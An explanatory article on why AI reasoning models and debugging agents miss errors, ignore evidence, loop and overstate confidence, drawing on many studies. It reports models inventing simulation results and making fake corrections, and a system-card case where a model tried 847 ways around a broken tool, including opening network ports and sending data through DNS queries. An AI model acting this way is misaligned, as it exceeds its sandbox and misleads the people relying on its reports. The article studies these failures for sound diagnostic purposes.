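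The researchers also inserted remarks into traces by one model, Qwen3-8B, that it had made an error early on. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4%, it made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing to reason from the same mistake. During later solutions, 64.2% of cases were fake corrections, 31.1% were refusals, and less than 5% were real corrections. A line such as "I should not assume the refresh worked" therefore has little value unless the next lines act on it. Although the result comes from a single small model, it also suggests that programmers should point out unsupported assumptions early.

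Reflection after a finished answer may be the least useful kind. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied reflection throughout the reasoning trace, using four models and four sets of mathematics problems. GPT-5 labelled each reflective step as a recheck, which goes over an earlier result, or a rethink, which changes the approach. For one model, Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, depending on the problem set. About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

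Long and colleagues then built a system that interrupts a recheck when similar ones in the past found nothing. It cut up to 20.3% of the text at about the same accuracy. The system doesn't interrupt rethinks, which they consider important for correcting a wrong approach. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had earlier shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with nearly the same accuracy, by blocking the word "wait" wherever the model gave it a low probability.

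Self-checks on mathematics are inefficient, but they find some mistakes. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, before it could review its work, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On one set of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%.

None of these studies tests debugging, and the models they use are small or more than a year old. A current frontier model may well correct itself more often. But self-checks should work better on mathematics than on debugging, where the prompt may lack the decisive fact.

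### When a weak check still helps

Even a poor check can be worth making. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simplified reasoner that solves a problem in *n* steps. At each step, the reasoner makes a proposal, which is correct with probability $\mu$, and checks it. If the check rejects the proposal, the reasoner makes another. If the check accepts even one wrong proposal, the final answer is wrong.

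The check can fail in two ways. It rejects a correct step with probability $e_-$ and accepts a wrong one with probability $e_+$. If the model can retry as often as it likes, the step it finally accepts is correct with probability

$$p = \frac{\mu\,(1-e_-)}{\mu\,(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)\,e_+}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with acceptance as the evidence. The model's accuracy is $\mu^n$ without checks and $p^n$ with them. $p$ is greater than $\mu$ exactly when the check is better than guessing, meaning $e_- + e_+ < 1$, which is the condition in the paper's theorem.

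The weak re-reading from the worked example passes because its error rates add up to 0.9, which is less than 1. It rejects 20% of what is true and accepts 70% of what is false. It would raise accuracy from 35% to 40% on a ten-step problem where each step has a 90% chance of being right. A check with both error rates at 5% would raise accuracy to 94%.

The theorem assumes that each retry is a fresh draw and that the check has the same chance of catching a mistake every time, which may not hold for a diagnosis. A model that takes for granted that the refresh worked will accept that step at every review. For this mistake $e_+$ is 1, so the two rates can't add up to less than 1, and extra reviews don't help. Retrying also requires that the model sometimes proposes the right step, because a rule for rejecting explanations can't find a true cause that the model never proposes.

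Yu and colleagues also analyse a reasoner that redoes the previous step after several failed attempts at the current one. On long problems, this works better than only retrying the current step, provided the reasoner gets enough attempts and rejects proposals more often after a mistake than when its earlier steps are correct. In debugging, a model that has rejected every explanation on its list should likewise reconsider what it accepted earlier.

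Their experiments used tiny models, with 1 million to 16 million parameters, that did multiplication and Sudoku. The models learned to check steps from examples that a rule-based program had labelled right or wrong. Checking improved accuracy as long as the models didn't reject too many correct steps. Reinforcement learning made them reflect more often but did little to reduce the errors in their checks. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two much larger models, where reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

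### Whether agents use the evidence they collect

An external check gives an agent information that a self-check can't, but the agent still has to use it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others were closer to debugging, such as identifying the unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample, or working out a hidden network of resistors by measuring between pairs of points. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

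To examine the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 code a sample of the traces in which agents wrote down their thoughts between actions. In the first pass, the model labelled passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. In the second, it linked related passages, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted. Every label and link needed a supporting quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the trace. The researchers could then search for patterns, such as hypotheses that no test addressed. In a check on 25 traces, human coders agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time.

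In 68% of the traces, the agent collected a result and then didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. Agents revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of traces and never updated any belief in 71%. They ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. Agents ignored evidence less often on tasks that required hypotheses (60%) than on routine procedures (82%).

The 68% includes any trace with an ignored result, even if the agent used all the others. The 26% is not a success rate, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. An agent may also use a result without saying so. The 53% for untested hypotheses is harder to dismiss, because a test is an action and appears in the trace.

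The researchers gave some agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. On two hypothesis-driven tasks, identifying ions and identifying molecules from their spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changed with it, a method that doesn't depend on the content of the trace. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from a biology benchmark, each with a data file of gene activity measurements from individual cells. For every question, they made further versions of the file. One only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels, another removed the evidence for the right answer, and a third reversed the evidence so that the data supported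 a different option. They used a statistic fixed in advance to confirm that each change had the intended effect. The same agent then worked on every version, starting from scratch each time.

In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the file. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as the only option left, and the benchmark counted the answer as correct.

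The Claude agents (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the data only if it was correct, it changed or came with a warning when the data were removed, and it followed the data when they were reversed. By that standard, accuracy was 41%. When the data were reversed to support another option, the agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the data were removed, the agents reported in 35% of runs that they didn't have enough data to decide the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

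Keeping the original answer may sometimes be reasonable. Suppose a biologist gives a textbook fact odds of 99 to 1 and then sees a contrary result with a likelihood ratio of 1/19. The odds are still about 5 to 1 in favour of the textbook, so the biologist should suspect the data. But the biologist would mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer did not. The format also forced the agents to choose an answer. When "the provided data are insufficient" was added as an option, they gave the original answer less than half as often once the evidence was gone.

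The most informative part of the study used ten questions about genes. The researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, so the agents could still use the evidence but not remembered facts. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs in which the agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents had been able to read the data all along, but had often relied on what they already knew instead.

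An agent can't have memorised the contents of a shop's database, but it may still hold general beliefs, such as that a failed job raises an alarm, and these could override a log in the same way. A programmer can test for this with the same method. If the agent cites the job's log as evidence that the stale copy is to blame, the programmer can give a new session the same material, but with a log showing that the refresh succeeded. If the agent still blames the copy and doesn't comment on the log, its diagnosis wasn't based on the log.

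Asking a second model to review the diagnosis is a weaker safeguard, at least if that model has been given an expected answer. Zhang and Li gave two models the original answers and had them grade the runs with reversed evidence. Like the benchmark's scoring, the graders nearly always favored runs that ignored the reversal over runs that followed it. They did much better when told to judge whether the answer followed from the data.

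### The arithmetic is not the main problem

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models are bad at updating probabilities, using invented worlds of fictional proteins. The model received the starting probability of each of eight protein classes, the exact probabilities governing each of six experiments, and the results so far. It had to state how probable each class now was, and the researchers compared its answers with an exact or simulated calculation.

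With reasoning switched off, all five open models tested were far from the correct values. By the end, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did an agent that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer, and the strongest, Gemma-4-31B, stayed close to the exact calculation throughout. Their remaining errors were numerical slips, and they often rechecked a correct result for thousands of tokens.

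In a harder version, no formula gives the answer and the model has to simulate the process. The models recognised this without a hint, but when they couldn't run code, they reported made-up simulation results. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct values. The made-up results matter more to anyone reading a diagnosis, because they show that a model can attribute a number to a test it never ran.

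These models did well when the prompt supplied every probability and asked for an updated belief, but the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied had to recognize on their own that a result mattered. A debugging prompt is much more like the second situation. It doesn't include how probable a configuration entry would be if the refresh had failed, and an agent that never considers that probability won't benefit from being able to do the calculation. The comparison between the studies is rough because they used different models.

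### Tying each change of belief to evidence

If agents don't reliably check what a result means for each explanation, the software around them can require it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes such a system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction and a starting probability, and gives its reasons. After that, it can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. If the evidence comes from a computation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Without that certification, the system records the evidence but does not change the probability.

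The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If it can't test a hypothesis any further, it must mark it as dormant and say why. The system never deletes or overwrites an entry. For example, one hypothesis entered the record at 0.35, and the agent marked it as refuted after a piece of evidence lowered its probability to 0.16.

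Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about why certain compounds prefer certain crystal structures, mostly with GPT-5.5. On one question, they compared it with an ordinary planning agent that used the same model and scientific tools, running each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of the steps they classified on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The agent with the protocol usually went from a hypothesis to a test, and from evidence to a change of belief. It proposed one textbook mechanism with a belief of 0.50, refuted it when the belief had fallen to 0.14, and then refuted a refined version too.

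The comparison partly measures the protocol, because one agent had a command for recording beliefs and the other did not. It doesn't show that the protocol leads to more correct conclusions. The agent also estimates the probabilities itself instead of calculating them with a formula, and it certifies its own evidence. An agent that misreads a result can therefore produce an orderly record based on that mistake. Someone else can still find the mistake, because the record shows which evidence changed which belief.

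No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5, and all of them ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say this could mean either that the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that warranted them, or that it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough.

The data partly support both readings. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones. Many of the high starting values therefore reflected earlier tests, which fits the favourable reading. But a merged hypothesis that starts at 0.81 is already past the threshold for "supported", and a weak test will leave it there. One way to decide between the readings would be to give the agent a plausible but false hypothesis with a high starting probability and see whether the agent chooses a test that could refute it.

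The protocol also needs a capable model. GPT-5.5 reached a conclusion on every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of them open on average. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

### Writing down what each rejection rests on

A programmer can get much of the benefit without special software by asking the agent to keep a short table. For every explanation it wants to drop, the agent writes down the reason, where the reason comes from, and whether the evidence would look different if the explanation were true. For the missing orders, the table looks like this:

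| Explanation | Reason for rejecting it | Where the reason comes from | Different if the explanation were true? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: date cut-off | The orders came in at noon | Observed in the order records | Yes, the times would be close to midnight | Rejected |
| B: duplicate removal | The identifiers are unique | Observed in the order records | Yes, an identifier would occur twice | Rejected |
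| C: stale copy | The refresh worked that evening | Guessed from the configuration file | No, the entry would be there anyway | Open |

A reason counts as observed only if it comes from the user's material or a command's output. The agent should copy the relevant line instead of paraphrasing it, so that a gap like the one in the row for C is obvious. An explanation stays open if the reason for rejecting it is a guess, or if the evidence would look the same whether or not the explanation were true. "Open" means that the agent has no grounds yet for leaving the explanation out, not that the explanation is probable.

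Because models sometimes invent results, the programmer should compare the copied lines with the tool output that the agent software recorded. Copying also tends to reveal unstated assumptions. For instance, the rejections of A and B assume that the code the agent read is the version that ran that night. If the programmer later finds that an older version was running, both explanations become possible again, and the table shows which reasons to reconsider.

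The agent can fill in every row of the table except the one for C by rereading its trace and the material it already has. To fill in the row for C, it has to look for the three orders in the copy.

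## Why a model returns to an explanation it has already rejected

In the trace about the missing orders, the model rejected all three explanations and then went back to the date cut-off. Going back can be reasonable when there is new information. For example, a programmer who learns that the shop's server keeps its clock in another time zone has a good reason to reconsider the cut-off. The trace was a reasoning loop because the model had learned nothing new since rejecting that explanation.

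### Three kinds of repetition

"Looping" can mean at least three different things, and researchers have measured them on different tasks.

| Kind | In the missing-orders case | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | The sentence "The orders came in at noon" fills page after page | Competition mathematics, long arithmetic, puzzles, some programming tasks |
| Return in new words | The model rejects the date cut-off, proposes a time-zone error and rejects that for the same reason | Competition mathematics and puzzles |
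| Switching between two answers | The model works out that the copy was stale but keeps writing that the filter was wrong | Training transcripts of two Anthropic models |

Models probably repeat themselves verbatim when debugging too, because this repetition depends largely on how they generate text. They may also return to a rejected explanation of a bug in new words. This is a plausible inference from mathematics and puzzles, where such loops tend to begin when a model can't make progress. Switching between two answers has been reported in code, but the examples concern variable names, not the cause of a fault.

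### Temperature, size and distillation

When the software picks the next token, a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much it leaves to chance. If the model gives token *i* the score $z_i$, the software picks it at temperature *T* with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token, and at 0 the software always picks it, a method called greedy decoding.

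In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word fragments at least 20 times, so the study measures verbatim repetition.

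Every model looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Most models also looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest third of problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest third.

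Many small reasoning models learn by distillation, in which a student model trains on text written by a larger teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues suspect that loops come from errors in what the student learned. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size, because this student has about a twentieth of its teacher's parameters.

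The training text may matter too. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, ordinary chat models rarely looped, while the reasoning models built from them looped often. Reasoning traces contain many restatements and fresh starts, so a model trained on them learns to go back. Some additional reinforcement learning made little difference in the one family where the researchers could compare models with and without it.

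### When going back is easier than going on

One of the problems asks for the letters A to L to be arranged into six two-letter words, and for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains a G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible arrangements correctly. It then repeatedly derived that each word is a sorted pair of letters, until it was repeating one sentence about this endlessly. The researchers gave QwQ-32B the trace up to the final loop, and QwQ-32B, also using greedy decoding, made substantial progress from there.

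Pipis and colleagues explain such loops with a simple model. Suppose that at some point in the training traces, the next step leads forward with probability $1-p$ and back to the beginning with probability $p$. The right step forward differs from problem to problem, and the student can't predict which of $n$ candidates is right, so it does best by giving each one $(1-p)/n$. The step back is always the same and easy to learn, so it keeps the full $p$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each step forward gets 0.14, which makes going back the most probable single step even though 70% of the training examples went forward. The researchers call this risk aversion.

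The same figures show what temperature does. Applying the formula for the sampling temperature to one option at 0.3 and five at 0.14 gives these chances:

| Temperature | Chance of going back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 30% |

At higher temperatures, the student soon goes forward, but it still picks the correct step out of five only a fifth of the time.

To see whether real networks behave like this, the researchers trained small ones, with about 85 million parameters, on walks through an artificial map. A start point leads to a junction, where five paths branch off to separate dead ends, one of which is the goal. Each move in the walks led towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is at the junction. With greedy decoding, the trained network mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction,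 and it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With shorter paths, where the right choice is easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

In another version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong path and then started again. At a temperature of 1, the network now reached the goal about 72% of the time. But its walks averaged 67.4 in length, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, because its probabilities at the junction were still wrong.

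### When every restart repeats the mistake

A different trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B looks more like the one about the missing orders. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model misapplied the rule for divisibility by 11 and reached a contradiction. It restarted several times, and each time it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. The model does move forward after each restart, but an unexamined error leads it back to the same contradiction. In the missing-orders case, the belief that the refresh worked is such an error.

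Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern on the map by removing the hard decision. The training walks now took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after every wrong dead end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained network gave some paths slightly higher probabilities than others, and tended to favor the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding turned this slight bias into a loop. The network found the goal in only 44% of cases and visited its most-used path almost 12 times on average.

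When the network returned to the junction, its first choice was the same as on its previous visit in about 80% of cases, and its second choice was the same in about 60%. Copying its earlier choice could explain the repeated first choices, but not the repeated second choices, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice. The preference must therefore come at least partly from what the network had learned.

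Raising the temperature here increased the success rate to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were about as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the learned probabilities are nearly right, but it is only a stopgap when they are far off. Many providers of open reasoning models recommend a fairly high temperature for this reason.

The researchers also changed the training walks to favour paths not yet visited. The network then found the goal every time with greedy decoding and never took the same path twice, so training can teach a network not to go back. On the map, a dead end never leads to the goal, but a model looking for a bug may have rejected the right explanation and need to return to it.

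Once a loop has begun, it tends to strengthen itself. In real traces, the model's confidence in the next token rose as the text repeated. On the map, the researchers produced the same effect by adding one endless loop to every thousand training examples. These loops were too few to change the network's behaviour at first, but after some repetitions the probability of going back rose towards 1.

The map is much simpler than any real reasoning task, and Pipis and colleagues say that other factors probably contribute to loops in real models. They retrained the small networks after learning that they had handled padding incorrectly, so earlier versions of the paper give different figures for the map.

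### Circling in meaning before repeating in words

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems built to provoke loops. Three of its seven tasks require long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places. The other four are puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The prompt tells the model to show every step. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences and are the kind that matters for a diagnosis.

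Ordinary chat models produced statement loops in less than 3% of cases, while some small reasoning models produced them in more than a third. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, looped in 0.3% of cases with reasoning switched on. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose tasks that cause loops. On AIME problems, no model looped in more than 10% of cases.

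Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their own figures for two model families suggest that the disagreement is smaller than it looks:

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
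| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Within each family, larger models produced fewer statement loops. Numerical loops don't follow this pattern, and in Qwen3 they became more common with size, so combining the two counts hides the trend. But size is not the main factor, because the smallest Qwen3 model produced far fewer statement loops than the largest distilled one. Distillation doesn't always increase statement loops, though. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 produced them in 6.3% of cases, less often than Qwen3-8B itself.

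The paper's most relevant finding for debugging is that a model can start returning to the same ideas before it repeats the same words. For each sentence in a trace, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar averages. In a looping trace, the sentences began to alternate between the same few groups well before the model repeated any of them verbatim. The groups correspond only roughly to meanings, and a trace with sound reasoning can also return to an earlier group. Still, the result suggests that restating an earlier idea in new words can be an early stage of verbatim repetition.

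Statement loops often began at an impasse, where the model could neither find a solution nor stop trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition. The model also gave these words more attention, which is the weight it puts on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Duan and colleagues believe these words help cause the loop. But a stuck model would probably write "Wait" more often anyway, so the words may be only a symptom.

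According to the paper, models stay in a loop because their attention follows a V-shaped pattern, in which they attend mostly to the very beginning of the text and to roughly the last 128 tokens. This is normally harmless, but if those recent tokens consist of repetitions, the model attends mainly to them, which makes another repetition more likely. This fits the growing confidence that Pipis and colleagues observed. The evidence is a correlation, though. A stronger test would be to change the attention and check whether the model leaves the loop.

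If the explanation is right, running a test may help an agent in two ways. The result provides information, and the recent part of the trace then includes text that the model did not write.

### Loops in failed attempts

Unlike these two studies, *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) counts how often a model goes back to a step it has explicitly rejected. The count is in an appendix to the paper's theory of how models learn from their own failed attempts.

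In the theory, an attempt is a path of up to *n* steps. After each failure, the model labels a step as wrong, which lowers the odds of taking that step again by a constant factor. If it identifies the first wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only moderately with the length of the problem, whereas with independent attempts the number can grow exponentially. But if the model can only find mistakes in the second half of the path, its chance of starting with the right step does not improve for the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is 1,024 attempts for a problem with 20 steps.

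The theory assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues examined failed answers to AIME problems by three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to see how often real models violate this assumption. The table shows the share of those answers in which the model resumed from a step it had marked as wrong.

| Model size | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
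| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Loops are common in the failures of small models, and here too they become rarer with size and with more randomness. The figures cover only failed answers, so they don't show how often successful ones loop. They also don't show that the loops caused the failures, because a model that can't solve a problem may loop until it reaches its length limit. The appendix doesn't explain how the researchers identified returns to a rejected step, which can take judgement when the wording changes.

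### Switching between two answers

A model can also reach a conclusion and then fail to write it down. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and gives an example from training. Asked for the area of a triangle, the model correctly worked out 24. It then wrote 48, remarked that it kept writing 48 by accident, and wrote it again. After many corrections, it worked out 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

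Anthropic traces this to a mistake in the training data. The answer key for the problem listed 48, so training had rewarded the wrong number. The model had apparently memorised 48, but its reasoning kept producing 24. Analysis of the model's internal activity supports this: a feature that promotes the output "48" was already active during the problem statement.

The card doesn't give a frequency for thrashing. An internal feature related to panic was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, but it was also active in many long traces without thrashing. Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview reports thrashing in around 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% lower than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model.

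According to the later card, thrashing also occurred with variable names in code, so the cause may be any memorised sequence, not just a wrong answer. The model usually recovered, but sometimes it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to be common outside training.

Thrashing is therefore too rare to explain most loops in a diagnosis. It also differs from the missing-orders loop, in which the model has no conclusion to write down. A programmer who can see the trace should still compare the last conclusion in it with the cause given in the answer.

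### Why new ideas don't find the missing orders

An obvious remedy for a loop is to make the model come up with something new. Suppose that each proposal repeats a rejected one with probability *r*, regardless of what came before. The average number of proposals up to and including the first new one is then

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

This is 10 at *r* = 0.9 and 2 at *r* = 0.5. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 makes about this difference in the example with five steps forward and one step back. Fewer repetitions save a lot of reasoning if the right explanation is among those the model has not tried.

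In the missing-orders case, the model has already rejected the right explanation, which is the stale copy. Avoiding rejected explanations more strictly would therefore make it less likely to find the cause. If *r* fell to 0, it would propose something new every time, perhaps a database lock or a crash in the report program, and every proposal would be wrong.

The rule from the theory by Wolf and colleagues shows how this could happen. The starting probabilities are the same as before, 30% for each of the three listed explanations and 10% for an unlisted cause. Each rejection multiplies an explanation's weight by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, the factor used in their simulations. After five trips around the loop, each listed explanation has been rejected five times and has 8% of its original weight. When the weights are rescaled to total 100%, each listed explanation has about 14%, and the unlisted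 cause has risen from 10% to about 57% without any evidence in its favour.

In the theory, a model that sometimes rejects a correct step can still reach the right answer, but the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to how often it makes that mistake. In a loop, every round adds another wrong rejection.

Returning to the stale-copy explanation wouldn't be enough either, unless the model also questioned its reason for rejecting that explanation. At the correction rate of about 5% found in the studies of mathematics, the model would need to return 20 times on average to notice its mistake, and probably more, because its reviews aren't independent.

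A loop can also be hard to notice when the model keeps trying different things. In one case from the Mythos Preview card, the model had to answer a simple question, but the tool for running commands returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get around this. It tried to write the output into file names, open network ports and send the data through DNS queries (requests that look up internet addresses). Many of these ideas were new, and each was an action outside the trace, but none produced a result the model could use. After the first dozen failures, reporting that the tool was broken would have been more useful.

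### Recognising a loop

Verbatim repetition is easy to detect by counting repeated phrases, as Pipis and colleagues did, but it is harder to tell when a model returns to an explanation in new words. The best check is whether the model has received a new tool result, or noticed a new line in the existing material, since it last rejected the explanation.

Comparing the reasons for rejection also helps. The model rejects both the date cut-off and the time-zone error because noon is too far from midnight. The two explanations can therefore share one row in the agent's table of explanations, unless someone finds a time difference of about twelve hours.

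Users who see only a summary of the trace have to look for warning signs in the agent's actions. These include searching the same file repeatedly, running different commands that all return the same uninformative result, and, as in the Astropy case, rerunning the same test after each of several unrelated changes.

Companies that run their own models can also look inside them. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score $x_i$ that is higher when the model's activations resemble those in a loop. They then kept a running total,

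$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - c)$$

where *c* is the average score in traces without loops. A single suspicious sentence hardly matters, but a series of them pushes the total up, and the system raises an alarm if it stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight models, this method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops, an average of about 37 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of the traces without a loop. About half the traces in the test sets looped, but loops are rarer in practice, so most alarms would be false. If 50 of 1,000 traces looped, the rates for the 14-billion-parameter model (76% and 28%) would produce 38 correct alarms and 266 false ones, so only one alarm in eight would be right. That is too unreliable for stopping a model automatically, but it could be enough to prompt an external check that takes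 little compute.

### Getting out of a loop

An agent that keeps a record of what it has tried is less likely to try it again. In *TraceCoder*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repairs faulty programs written by language models. They observed that a model that learns only whether a test passed can break working code with one patch, then alternate between wrong versions. TraceCoder divides the work among three agents. One adds print statements to the program to show what happens as it runs. Another reads this output and a record of all failed repairs, considers why they failed and plans the next repair. The third changes the code. If a repair doesn't improve the program, the system restores the last good version.

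On one set of programming tasks, TraceCoder's success rate was up to 34% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods. The print statements and restored versions also contributed, so the result doesn't show how much the record helped by itself.

Every repair in TraceCoder's record failed a test, whereas a list of rejected explanations may include some that were never tested. If the agent in the shop noted only "stale copy: rejected", without recording where its reason came from, the note would make its mistake harder to correct.

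Another option is to start again in a fresh context, though the support for this is mostly theoretical. According to Wolf and colleagues, continuing after failed attempts is no better than making independent attempts if the model finds only its late mistakes. A new session also removes the repeated text that may be holding the model's attention. QwQ-32B's successful continuation suggests that a larger model can sometimes recover without a fresh start, but this was a single example.

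A fresh session can still make the same mistake, and with greedy decoding and an identical prompt it will usually produce much the same trace. The programmer should therefore change the prompt. For the missing orders, it should include the order records, code, configuration files and any test results, but leave out the earlier rejections. The programmer could also add that nobody has confirmed that the refresh worked.

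Retesting the reason for a rejection is the remedy that best fits the missing orders, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts the largest gains when a model finds its earliest mistake. They also planted single errors in arithmetic chains and solved equations, and asked a small Qwen model to find the first wrong step. It often named the right step but sometimes named a later one. Unlike a failed refresh, those errors were visible in the text.

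The agent should start with the rejection that has the weakest support, here the rejection of the stale copy, even if another explanation seems more interesting. It should ask for new explanations only if it finds that every rejection rests on something it has observed.

Developers can also train models to avoid repetitive loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method called Antidoom. It finds the token at which a loop begins and trains the model to make a sensible alternative more likely there, while leaving its other probabilities largely unchanged. An early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model looped in 10.2% of its answers to hard mathematics and programming prompts before this training and in 1.4% afterwards. Its benchmark scores also improved.

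These are the company's own figures for one small model, and they count repetitive text. They don't measure whether the model also became less likely to reword ideas it had rejected and return to them. If it still did this at least as often, its loops would be harder to spot than before.

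## Reporting the cause: when a guess is stated as a finding

An agent that has escaped from a loop or run out of ideas still has to tell the programmer something. The programmer often reads only this final message, so its wording is the main clue to how much the agent knows. But the wording can mislead, since a sentence like "The refresh ran that evening" reads the same whether the agent saw the refresh in a log or inferred it from a configuration file.

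### How the word "probably" gets lost

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. For a perfectly calibrated agent,

$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

at every level of confidence *c*. If an agent presents 100 diagnoses as certain and 80 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A report can be overconfident even when the guess behind it was well calibrated, because the agent may repeat the guess without its qualification.

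This could happen in the missing-orders case. Early in its trace, the agent writes that the copy was probably complete, because a refresh runs every evening. A page later it writes, "Since the copy was complete, the report program must have lost the orders." The model continues from both sentences, and nothing marks the second as a guess. When the session gets too long, the software replaces the older text with a summary, which keeps only the words "stale copy: ruled out". The agent then asks a second agent, which never sees the word "probably", to find the fault in the report program. The second agent finds suspicious time-zone code and names it as the cause, and the first agent passes this on to the programmer.

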